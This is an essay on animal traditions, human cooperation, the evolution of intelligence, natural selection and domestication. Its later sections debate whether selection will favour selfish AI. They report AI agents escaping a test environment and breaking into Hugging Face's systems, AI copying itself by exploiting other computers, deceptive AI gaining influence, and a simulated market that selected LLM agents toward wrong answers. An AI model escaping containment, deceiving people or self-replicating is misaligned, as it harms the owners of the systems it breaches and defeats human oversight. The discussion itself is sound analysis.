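Many animals have traditions. Some dolphins carry sponges to flush fish out of the seabed, and some killer whales make waves together to wash seals off ice floes. In 2024 two teams reported that other animals can learn things they could not have invented alone, which many researchers had thought only humans could do.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues built a puzzle box for bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, then push a red tab to reach sugar water. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The team trained a few bees by adding an extra reward after the first step, and removed that reward once the bees had learned the sequence. When untrained bees joined these demonstrators, 5 of 15 learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step.

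Edwin van Leeuwen's team gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 animals in all, a machine that dispensed peanuts if a chimpanzee picked up a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open and dropped the ball in. None managed it in three months. The team then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill by watching and practising.

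Both experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn what they could not invent, though a rare individual might eventually solve either puzzle untrained. Neither experiment shows culture accumulating, because human trainers supplied the invention and no bee or chimpanzee improved on it. The results suggest that accumulation in nature may be limited by how rarely animals invent something worth copying, as well as by how well they copy.

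Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. In their view, the traditions of other animals can build up for a while but then reach a limit, whereas people can keep adding to what they know. They suggest that this depends on our ability to hold long sequences of steps in mind and group them under smaller goals, as when someone makes a blade in order to shape an arrow shaft. Few studies have followed an animal tradition for long enough to check whether its improvement stops as they predict.

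Open-ended improvement also gives humans power over other species, because human techniques can improve faster than those species can adapt. Leafcutter ants developed their farming so slowly that the species around them had time to adapt. People could move into the Arctic by learning to sew furs and make harpoons, without waiting to evolve fur or blubber. The seals there had evolved ways to escape bears, but not hunters who could change their methods within a few generations.

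## Cooperation and rivalry among human groups

Many techniques, such as crewing a whaling boat or keeping an irrigation canal clear, need several people, however skilled each one is. In *Why humans run the world*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2015) argues that humans control the planet because no other animal cooperates both flexibly and in large numbers. He says that bees work together by the thousand but cannot reorganise themselves to meet a new threat, while chimpanzees and wolves cooperate more flexibly, but only with individuals they know personally. Harari would bet on a chimpanzee to outlive him on a desert island, but he would expect a thousand humans to beat a thousand chimpanzees easily.

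Yuval Noah Harari thinks strangers can cooperate because they believe the same invented stories. He argues that money, nations and human rights exist only in such stories, and that people who believe the same ones obey the same rules. He also thinks new stories let people reorganise quickly, as in France in 1789, when belief in the divine right of kings gave way almost overnight to belief in the sovereignty of the people. In the interview *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), he points out that nearly all of the world's 8 billion people now belong to the same trade networks.

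Harari slightly overstates the contrast between humans and ants. In a passage from *Sapiens* that Farnam Street quotes, he writes that ants and bees cooperate only with close relatives, but workers in an Argentine ant supercolony cooperate with huge numbers of ants that are hardly related to them. His claim that ants cooperate rigidly is stronger, since those ants cannot redesign their colonies within a lifetime.

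His claim also fits recent human dominance better than earlier dominance. The people who probably did much to wipe out the largest land mammals lived in small bands, without money or states. Cooperation among millions of strangers helps explain empires, industry and today's huge populations, but groups of a few dozen hunters who knew one another could have caused the earlier extinctions.

### How cooperation among non-relatives can last

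Hamilton's rule, which accounts for the sterile workers of ant colonies, most easily explains help between relatives. But people in small societies also help many non-relatives. Kim Hill and colleagues reported in 2011 that in 32 foraging societies, parents, children and siblings generally made up less than 10% of a band.

Cooperation is difficult because people can share its benefits without contributing. Suppose that 100 villagers can each do a day's work on a canal, and that each day's work yields food worth three days' work, which all 100 share equally. If they all work, each gains 3 − 1 = 2. A villager who stays at home while the other 99 work gains 99 × 3/100 = 2.97. Each does better by staying at home, but if they all do so, nobody gains anything.

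Reciprocity can solve the problem between two people. Suppose the helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 3, and after each meeting they meet again with probability w. A cheat who takes help and gives none gains 3 once, and then the partner stops helping. Two people who keep helping each other each gain 2 per meeting, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w), which is more than 3 if w is above one third. Reciprocity works badly in the canal village because a villager who stops working to punish one shirker also hurts the people who worked.

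Reputation extends cooperation to people who have never met, as when buyers in an online marketplace check a seller's reviews. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains that if people can choose their partners, they can choose cooperative ones, which benefits those who cooperate.

Punishment works in larger groups. A fine of 2 would leave the shirker in the canal village with 0.97, less than a worker gets. But imposing the fine takes time and makes enemies, so everyone would rather leave it to someone else. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) reviews several solutions. Many communities that share a fishery or a water supply let the enforcers keep the fines. Others exclude cheats from later joint ventures. People may also share a norm that failing to punish is itself an offence.

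Rules like these are institutions, arrangements that change what people gain by cooperating or cheating. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were taking too many fish. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on drawing lots for fishing spots and moving between them in turn. Anyone whose turn it was at a good spot would notice an intruder, so self-interest was enough to sustain the system.

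### Competition between cultural groups

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have pointed out that punishment can also sustain harmful rules. People are better off obeying even a harmful rule if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the burden of obeying. Neighbouring groups can therefore settle into different customs, and the customs that help a group grow, conquer or attract imitators spread. Biologists and anthropologists call this cultural group selection.

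In a hypothetical group of ten villages with canals, one village fines shirkers and the other nine do not. Both customs are stable; in the nine without fines, a lone volunteer would give up 1 unit and get back only 0.03. The village with fines has more food and founds new villages, so the ratio of villages with fines to those without rises by 20% each generation. A tenth of each village's people also move to other villages each generation. They adopt the local custom, so the villages keep their different customs. But the migrants bring their genes with them, which shrinks any genetic difference between villages by a tenth each generation.

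| Generation | Villages that fine shirkers | Genetic difference remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 41% | 35% |
| 20 | 81% | 12% |

The last column shows why many biologists doubt that selection between groups changed human genes much, even if it spread customs. Twenty generations is about 500 years, roughly the minimum time Smith gives for a custom to spread through conflict between groups.

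In a commonly cited case from what is now South Sudan, the Nuer expanded at the expense of the Dinka because they organised larger forces for war. Many Dinka joined the Nuer and took up their way of life, so Nuer customs spread faster than Nuer genes. Customs can also spread without violence. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts a radio antenna, which a neighbouring group of fishers can see and copy, with a good bookkeeping system, which may spread only because groups without one fail.

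If competition between culturally different groups shaped human cooperation, people should cooperate more readily with outsiders whose customs resemble their own. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports this pattern among 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya. The result supports the theory, but groups that work together also tend to become more alike, so the correlation alone cannot show whether the similarity or the cooperation came first.

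Critics generally accept that groups compete and that better-organised ones often win, but they dispute the models' assumptions about psychology. Some models require people to copy the majority even at a cost to themselves. *Why humans might help strangers* cites work in which non-conformists outcompete conformists, and other models in which conformity makes helping less likely to evolve. Smith reports that in economic games people tend to copy the players who earn most, who are often the most selfish. People punish cheats at their own expense, but in experiments designed to separate people's possible motives, they did so mainly when it could win them better treatment later.

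Part of the dispute is about the word "altruism". If two people split the proceeds of a project equally, but only one contributes, giving up 1 unit to produce 3, she gains 0.5 and her partner gains 1.5. Many who favour group selection call her altruistic because she does worse than her partner. Those who favour individual or kin selection call her self-interested because she does better than if she had done nothing. Smith notes that both descriptions predict the same evolutionary change.

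The stronger objection is that people often change their rules too fast for competition between groups to be the cause. Alanya changed its rules in a decade, and no rival village forced the change or supplied the design. A survey of 60 cultures also found that they approve of much the same things, such as helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. That similarity is hard to explain if punishment can sustain any rule, unless the groups with bad rules have already disappeared. The critics seem to be right about how cooperation begins within a village, but competition between groups probably does more to explain why large, organised societies have replaced most small ones.

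### Food sharing and specialisation

Food sharing shows how far local conditions can produce cooperation. Hadza hunters in Tanzania kill a large animal on only about one day in thirty each. If ten hunters share their meat and their luck is independent, the camp has a fresh kill on

1 − (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 29% of days

or about two days a week. A family could not eat a giraffe before it spoiled anyway, so giving most of it away costs little.

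Smith reports that societies with a recent common origin do not share food in especially similar ways, that cooperation differs between camps of the same people, and that it can change within a generation. This suggests that people adjust to their circumstances more than they follow inherited norms. Norms can also be poor evidence of behaviour. The Mukogodo of Kenya, for example, say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters.

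Economic games allow a more direct comparison between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. When Joseph Henrich and others ran it in fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, whose families work mostly on their own, to 58% among the people of Lamalera in Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews. Offers were generally higher where people traded more and where making a living required more cooperation. Cultural group selection could produce this pattern, but so could individuals learning which behavior benefits them where they live.

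Specialisation needs more trust than food sharing. A potter who supplies thirty families becomes more skilled than families that each make their own pots, but she has to rely on the others for food. Full-time crafts therefore occur mostly in farming societies, which have enough surplus food and customers. Knowledge is easier to exchange, because a person who explains how to make a trap still knows how to make it. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, argues that know-how therefore encouraged cooperation as well as helping people survive.

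### Whether dominance came before intelligence

The biologist Richard Alexander proposed around 1990 that ecological dominance led to high human intelligence, rather than the reverse. In his view, human ancestors first gained unusual protection from predators, hunger and bad weather. Humans then became "their own principal hostile force of nature", meaning that other people were the main threat to a person's survival and reproduction. He argued that competition with other people drove the evolution of high intelligence.

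Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, use "ecological dominance" to mean that competition within a species shapes its evolution more than outside forces do. By this definition, a dominant species need not be numerous or control which others survive. Kudzu, a fast-spreading vine, is successful but not dominant.

In their account, tools, weapons and possibly fire reduced deaths from outside causes, so populations grew. People then competed mainly with one another, in coalitions, and those who could predict what allies and rivals would do left more children. Rivals became harder to outwit as people got cleverer, unlike practical problems such as cracking a nut, so there was always something to gain from being cleverer still. Other evolutionary arms races run into limits. Male guppies' brighter tails, for example, attract predators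 as well as mates. Greater social intelligence, by contrast, would also have helped people find food and avoid predators, making them more dominant and the rivalry more important.

Explanations based on food or climate lead to different expectations:

| | If rivalry drove brain growth | If food or climate drove it | What Flinn, Geary and Ward report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Control over the environment grows before brains do, or together with them | Brains grow when ways of getting food change | Both changed about 1.8 million years ago |
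| Place | Most growth in rich, crowded areas | Most growth in harsh or variable areas | No clear link between climate and brain size |
| Pace | No need for jumps when foraging improves | Jumps when foraging improves | Steady growth, with no jump at the appearance of spears, bows or fish hooks |

The change 1.8 million years ago came with *Homo erectus*, which had smaller jaws and teeth than its ancestors, ate more meat and spread out of Africa. Its brain measured 600–1,057 cubic centimetres, compared with 343–560 in the earlier australopithecines, though its body was larger too. Brain size and control over the environment grew at about the same time, so the fossils do not show that dominance came first. A better diet could also have fed a larger brain directly, and Flinn, Geary and Ward accept that the timing fits explanations based on hunting and foraging. They rely more on the later steady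 growth in brain size, which does not match the known advances in hunting. But the fossils and tools are dated too roughly to rule out a closer match.

Stone tools clearly predate the growth in brain size. Flinn, Geary and Ward put the gap at more than half a million years, and tools from Lomekwi, Kenya, that archaeologists described in 2015 widen it to over a million. Toolmaking alone therefore did not quickly produce large brains. Flinn, Geary and Ward also claim that rivalry eliminated every other branch of the human family because only one species could occupy the human niche. This part of their case is weaker, since at least five human species were alive about 100,000 years ago, when most of the growth in brain size was already over.

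Khan reports in *The evolution of human intelligence* that David Geary, in a later study of fossil skulls, found that brain size increased most in areas with larger populations. Geary took this as evidence of social competition. The population figures are necessarily indirect because no census exists for such early periods. Larger populations also tend to live where there is plenty of food, which can support bigger brains whether or not people compete.

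In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other measures of social life. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body size. These results weaken the general idea that complex social life enlarges brains, but coalitions of armed humans could still have affected brain size in ways that monkey troops do not.

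Sterelny (2007), in *Social intelligence, human intelligence and niche construction*, combines the two explanations. He argues that human ancestors kept altering the conditions that later generations had to live in, and that changes in climate cannot explain why only one lineage became so intelligent, because they affected many. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* restates Alexander's model but calls several other social models plausible, including Sarah Hrdy's, which starts from shared childcare.

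In Alexander's model, as in Allan Wilson's idea that copying useful innovations led to larger brains, human intelligence is partly a result of human success. Intelligence also contributes to that success in the model, because each gain in intelligence would have led to further control over the environment.

### Telling cooperation and culture apart

Cooperation and culture are also hard to separate as causes. Much of human cooperation is cultural because people learn their norms from others, but culture needs some cooperation to begin with because learners need companions who tolerate them. Flinn suggests that cooperation within and between small groups that often split and merged made cumulative culture possible. Other works, such as Becoming Human, describe cognition, culture and cooperation as having evolved together.

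One way to separate the effects of social organisation and technique is to look for cases where only one of them changed. In Alanya, new rules improved a fishery without requiring better boats. The Nuer and Dinka both herded cattle in similar country, so the Nuer's advantage is better evidence for organisation than for technology. The Inuit of north-western Greenland who relearned how to make kayaks are closer to the opposite case. Records of how much food they caught before and after would help show what technique adds when social life stays much the same.

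*The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* reports that bonobo groups that prefer different prey tolerate each other, so peaceful contact between groups does not require a shared culture. If researchers followed such groups for decades and found that techniques hardly ever spread or improved, that would suggest tolerance alone does not lead to cumulative culture.

Archaeologists could also test whether contact between groups drove advances in technique. If it did, dated sites from many regions should show that toolkits usually became more complex after materials began to travel further. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, people about 300,000 years ago made tools from obsidian, a volcanic glass, that came from 25 to 50 kilometres away. They may have walked to the source themselves, but if they got the obsidian by exchange, cooperation between groups is far older than Harari's account suggests.

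## Natural selection as the cause of human expansion

Cooperation and culture explain how people became able to spread across the planet, but not why they kept spreading when they could have stayed few. Natural selection may explain why. Genes that lead their carriers to leave more descendants become more common, so living things inherit the drives that helped their ancestors reproduce. On this hypothesis, species expand whenever conditions let them, and human expansion owes more to reproduction and evolved drives than to intelligence. Expansion can mean growth in the number of people or in the energy and materials they use.

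In the 2019 Scientific American article "Don't Fear the Terminator," the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced because intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Natural selection gave even very simple animals the instincts to survive and reproduce. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors win status, so people easily confuse it with a wish to dominate. Zador and LeCun suggest we would be less likely to confuse the two if we had evolved from orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over mates.

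The argument combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Natural selection makes populations grow.
- Natural selection gives animals a wish to dominate.
- An intelligent system that selection did not produce would neither multiply nor wish to dominate.

### Selection and population growth

Selection acts on every species, and most species are not growing. Selection changes how common a gene is compared with its rivals, which need not make the population larger. In the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, the commenter TekhneMakre illustrates this with a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone. Suppose carriers leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, and each carrier slightly reduces everybody's offspring, by 20% in total once the whole population carries the gene. If carriers start as 10% of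 the population, they make up 93% after fifty generations. By then the population is shrinking by about 11% per generation.

Natural selection also acted on people throughout the long period of very slow population growth before farming, so it cannot by itself explain why growth later sped up several hundredfold.

The main change in recent centuries was a fall in death rates. If women have six children each and four die before adulthood, the population stays level. If only one dies, each generation is two and a half times as large as the last, even though the drive to reproduce hasn't changed. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* gives world life expectancy as 46 years in 1950 and nearly 74 in 2026.

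Birth rates then fell too, from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 3.3 in 1990 and about 2.2 in 2026, according to the same statistics. World population grew by 1.74% in 1950 and by more than 2% a year in the 1960s, and it now grows by less than 1% a year. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s, at around 10.3 billion.

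The peak may come sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it in 2056. They think fertility probably fell below the replacement level in 2026. At the replacement level, each generation has just enough children to replace itself, which takes about 2.1 births per woman where few children die and more elsewhere.

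Italy, Spain and South Korea are rich and well fed, and parents there could raise more surviving children than almost anyone in history. Yet women in all three countries have fewer than 1.4 children on average, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*. This contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, that people expand because selection gave them a drive to have as many descendants as possible. Selection gave people desires that used to result in children, above all the desire for sex, and contraception lets them satisfy that desire without having children.

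### Energy use where birth rates fell

Total energy use is population multiplied by energy use per person, so a country can use more energy while its families shrink. The rounded figures below compare 1965 with 2023. They leave out firewood and other traditional fuels, so they exaggerate the rise in energy use in countries that were poor in 1965.

| | Births per woman | Population multiplied by | Energy per person multiplied by | Total energy multiplied by |
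| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 5 → 0.7 | 1.8 | 25 | 45 |
| China | 6 → 1 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| World | 5 → 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.65 | 4 |

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributed. Population growth accounts for about 15% of the rise in South Korea's energy use and 20% of the rise in China's. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, while its energy use has kept growing. Worldwide, though, population growth accounts for over 60% of the rise, so reproduction still contributed substantially to human expansion in this period.

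Energy use per person does not always rise as families shrink. Americans each use about a fifth less energy than in the 1970s, and the British about a third less than in 2000, partly because both now import goods whose production uses energy in other countries. Land use has followed population more closely. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people's share of the yearly plant growth on land (HANPP) rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. The population nearly quadrupled over that period, while the share per person fell by about half, mainly because farmers got more food from each field. A shrinking population could therefore reduce the human share of plant growth even if each person became richer. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, treats falling fertility as a risk to long-term energy demand.

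These figures show that expansion can continue for decades after reproduction slows, at least where people started out poor. A looser version of the hypothesis, that evolved drives for food, comfort and status cause expansion and that large families were only one result, is probably true but incomplete. Humans share these drives with chimpanzees, so the drives cannot explain why only humans multiplied their energy use. Accumulated technique better explains how much people can get of what they want, although selection helps explain why they want it.

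### Whether people still serve their genes

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses contraception to warn about AI. Natural selection shaped apes for genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they pass on, by giving them hunger and a sex drive. When their human descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they invented condoms instead of starting to pursue it. Soares fears that an AI trained for one purpose could likewise pursue something else once it became capable enough.

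Cannell replies that Soares focuses on how humans spread their genes and ignores the result. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligent species usually lost interest in breeding, we might find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out. He also thinks some people, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines, have deliberately tried to have descendants.

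The missing ruins are weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have reached that level of technology, and one success with no failures is consistent with many failure rates. Cannell also acknowledges that the evidence is biased, because people could not discuss the question if their ancestors had failed in this way.

Cannell's critics object mainly to his use of population size as the measure of success. TekhneMakre argues that selection promotes genes that become more common relative to others, so the size of the human population is irrelevant. People knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. Few men, for example, compete to donate sperm, though a donor can father dozens of children at almost no expense. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, and that a gene that drives its species extinct disappears with it. TekhneMakre accepts that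 this happens but thinks it accounts for very little of what selection has done.

The critics seem right about motives, the subject of Soares's warning. Cannell is right that the mismatch has not yet ruined the species. Some writers go further and count anything that lasts, including ideas and tools, as a success of selection, so a long human future would fulfil selection's objective. By that definition a rock is also a success, and it is hard to see what could count against the claim.

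Low fertility may also be temporary. One commenter on Cannell's essay expects groups with more children, such as the Amish, to replace those with fewer. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years, a rate that would take them past 10 billion in about 300 years. This assumes that their children keep the same customs and stay in the community, and another commenter doubts that any group can stay so isolated from outside influence. Still, 300 years is only about a dozen generations, so a few decades of falling birth rates can't show that humans have permanently escaped selection for reproduction.

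### Selection and the wish to dominate

Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, citing differences between the sexes. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Nothing indicates that male elephants are much cleverer than females, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that intelligence alone does not create a wish for rank. Testosterone is a less convincing explanation, since female bonobos often outrank males by forming alliances.

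The examples also count against the claim that selection always produces a wish to dominate. Selection shaped female elephants and orangutans as much as it shaped the males. It produces fighting where fighting leads to more offspring, as it does for a male who can win several mates.

Rank within a group is also different from power over other species. Argentine ants eliminate native ants without wanting to, and the people who hunted giant ground sloths presumably wanted meat. Even if Zador and LeCun are right about motives, a system with no interest in dominance could still displace others while pursuing another goal. The thesis of instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect this even without natural selection, because it holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

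### Selection acting on AI systems

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends on AI never undergoing natural selection. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He argues that AI meets them because AI systems differ from one another, developers build new models from old ones, and companies copy whatever sells. AI generations could also pass in minutes, so selection could change AI very quickly.

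Hendrycks expects the resulting AIs to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI never to get caught breaking it, the rival's AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies imitate the rival. He also cites male lions, which kill cubs fathered by other males to make the mothers mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

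He relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait z changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures how much successors differ from the individuals they copy. The equation applies to genes, languages and software.

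The equation also applies whether the selector is a predator or a person. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this. Dogs vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have mostly selected them for obedience and killed the ones that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to train, release and retire. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill, as people breed fighting dogs.

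Hendrycks can answer that competition takes the choice away from the breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. They admit that AI has far more uses than aircraft and is harder for its makers to understand. They think these differences make accidents more likely but give no reason to expect selection for selfishness.

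*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) suggests how breeding can still go wrong. In the experiment, 20 copies of one language model worked on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned the payment rules.

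| Market | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine of 500 for a wrong answer | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge of 1 per token, no fine | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payment, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The second market charged agents for each token, a short piece of text, so writing out their working cost them money. An agent that used 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt within five rounds. The survivors descended from agents with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and they were usually wrong. Accuracy and length go together in this model, so charging for length unintentionally favored wrong answers. The third market was used to estimate the copying term in the Price equation, which is the effect of rewording alone. Rewording tended to raise accuracy, though not by a statistically significant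 amount, so selection must have caused the collapse in accuracy.

The experiment used one model, one task and a market where correctness did not affect payment. Customers who checked the sums would soon stop paying. A tendency to give cheap wrong answers is very different from a wish to dominate. The result does support a narrower worry, that selecting for one trait can change another that nobody is monitoring.

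Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make the related objection that breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could have a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 1,000. If it did a million tasks a day, it could then fail a thousand times daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is a risk but notes that dog breeders also judged only behaviour and appearance for thousands of years. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because one badly bred dog can do only limited harm.

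Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think that deceptive AI could gain influence over people and use it to reproduce. Boudry argues that an AI's deception is not self-interested, because the AI's future copies do not depend on whether the deception succeeds, whereas the survival of a moth's genes depends on its camouflage. He grants that language models can imitate deceptive humans. This weakens the claim that AI would lack human drives because it did not evolve, since these models learn from text written by people, who did evolve.

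A reader replied to Boudry's essay by citing the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a good counterexample to the idea that AI systems do only what people ask. It is weaker evidence for natural selection, because the attack did not come from generations of competing variants. Agents can cause this kind of harm just by pursuing a task.

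Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Müller and colleagues point to reports that AI systems have already copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

Humans could also lose some control over AI reproduction without any AI escaping, as AI systems take over more of the design of their successors. Boudry and Friederich expect such AIs to plan their own evolution, so selection would not be blind. This foresight would protect people only if the AIs' goals matched human goals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar condition. In the model, humans can favour helpful AIs by giving them resources or restoring them after failures, but if humans cannot target that help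 accurately enough, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even among AIs that cannot restore themselves.

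## Domesticated and commensal species

Humans control the reproduction of cattle, chickens and dogs, so all three are domesticated by the test that Boudry and Friederich apply to AI. These animals have become extremely abundant under human control. Our World in Data estimates that livestock and pets make up 59% of the total weight of mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%. Cattle alone account for 38%, slightly more than people. Farmed pigs weigh as much as all marine mammals combined.

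Poultry make up about 71% of the weight of all birds, but their share could be anywhere from 56% to 86% because one method of estimating wild birds gives 5 million tonnes and another gives 24 million. Fish and arthropods outweigh all of these animals. Livestock make up only 4% of animal biomass, measured in carbon, according to Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life*.

Commensal species, such as the house mouse, also owe much of their abundance to people, but nobody breeds them. They are wild animals that live off human settlements, where they are often unwanted.

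### How domestication works

Domestication favours animals that can live near people. Those that panic in a pen injure themselves, eat badly or escape, so calmer animals leave more young even before anyone chooses which ones mate. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* describes tameness as the main trait under selection in early domestication. Keepers also raise survival by feeding the animals through the winter and driving off predators, and they eventually choose which animals breed. Herd size then depends mainly on how many animals people want and can feed.

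Keepers also decide when the animals die. In a population of steady size, the average lifespan equals the number alive divided by the number that die each year. The world has roughly 26 billion chickens, and people slaughter about 75 billion a year:

26 / 75 ≈ 0.35 years

The average chicken lives for about 18 weeks, though a hen can live for several years. People can also control mating. Breeders have given commercial turkeys such heavy breasts that the males can barely mate, so workers inseminate the hens by hand. Without people, these turkeys would probably die out within a generation.

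In *Size Reduction in Early European Domestic Cattle*, Manning, Timpson and colleagues (2015) used more than 28,000 bone measurements to show that central European cattle lost a third of their body mass between about 5600 and 1500 BCE. The team found some support for the idea that herders who wanted more meat bred cows before they were fully grown, and that these cows had smaller calves. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, according to *Insight into the introduction of domestic cattle and the process of Neolithization*. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle.

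### Smaller brains

Cattle have smaller brains for their size than aurochs had. Balcarcel, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *The mammalian brain under domestication*, reviewed a century of comparisons between domestic mammals and their wild relatives and found a similar reduction in most species. These are some of the results after allowing for body size:

| Animal | Reduction in brain size | A reason for caution |
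| --- | --- | --- |
| Pig | 34% | Another study, which measured braincases, gives 18.5% |
| Dog | 29% | The wolves that gave rise to dogs are extinct |
| Cattle | 26% | One study, with only 13 aurochs |
| Sheep | 24% | The wild sheep were a close relative of the true ancestor |
| Rabbit | 13% | The domestic rabbits were four times as heavy |
| Rat | 6–17% | The result depends on how researchers allow for body size |
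| Mouse | none | The study does not give the number of wild mice |

The cattle result comes from *Intensive human contact correlates with smaller brains* (2021), which also compared 317 domestic cattle from 71 breeds with one another. Dairy cattle, which farmers breed for docility, had much smaller brains than bullfighting cattle, which breeders select for aggression. Extra wild ancestry probably doesn't explain the difference, because *The genomic legacy of aurochs hybridisation in ancient and modern Iberian cattle* finds that fighting cattle have about the same share of aurochs ancestry as other western European breeds, roughly 20%.

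The team estimated brain size from the outside of the skull and used muzzle width to adjust for body size, so a breed with an unusually broad muzzle would wrongly appear to have a small brain. *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus*, based on weighed brains, reports no significant effect of breed. The standardised farm cattle in that study may have been too alike in temperament to show one.

An experiment gives better evidence that selection for tameness can itself change the brain. Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen bred red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, for either high or low fear of humans (*Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, 2017). After only five generations, the fearful birds had heavier brains than the tame ones, both in absolute terms and relative to body weight.

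Estimates of how much brains shrank under domestication can depend heavily on which wild relative is used for comparison. Older studies compared domestic cats with European wildcats, but domestic cats descend from African wildcats, which have smaller brains. Lesch, Kitchener and colleagues (2022), in *Cranial volume and palate length of cats, Felis spp., under domestication*, measured 102 skulls, including both kinds of wildcat. For a skull 80 millimetres long, their model gives a braincase of about 28 cubic centimetres in a domestic cat, 30.5 in an African wildcat and 40 in a European one. At that length, the domestic cat's braincase is about 8% smaller than the African wildcat's and 30% smaller than the European wildcat's.

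Differences in body size can also make brain size comparisons misleading. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, found that farmed male mink in Poland had skulls 15% longer than those of wild American males, and braincases 14% larger. But a skull 15% longer has about 50% more volume if its proportions are the same, so the farmed animals' relative braincase size was 23% smaller. Breeders had enlarged the body faster than the brain. Feral mink, descended from escaped or released farm animals, regained most of their relative braincase size, mainly because their bodies shrank while their braincases stayed about the same size.

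A smaller brain doesn't necessarily make a domestic animal worse at learning. Pohle and colleagues cite studies in which domestic rats and dogs outperformed their wild counterparts in social cognition, learning and memory. In *Brain–Behavior Differences in Premodern and Modern Lineages of Domestic Dogs*, Barton, Smaers and colleagues (2025) found that modern breeds have an enlarged neocortex compared with older lineages.

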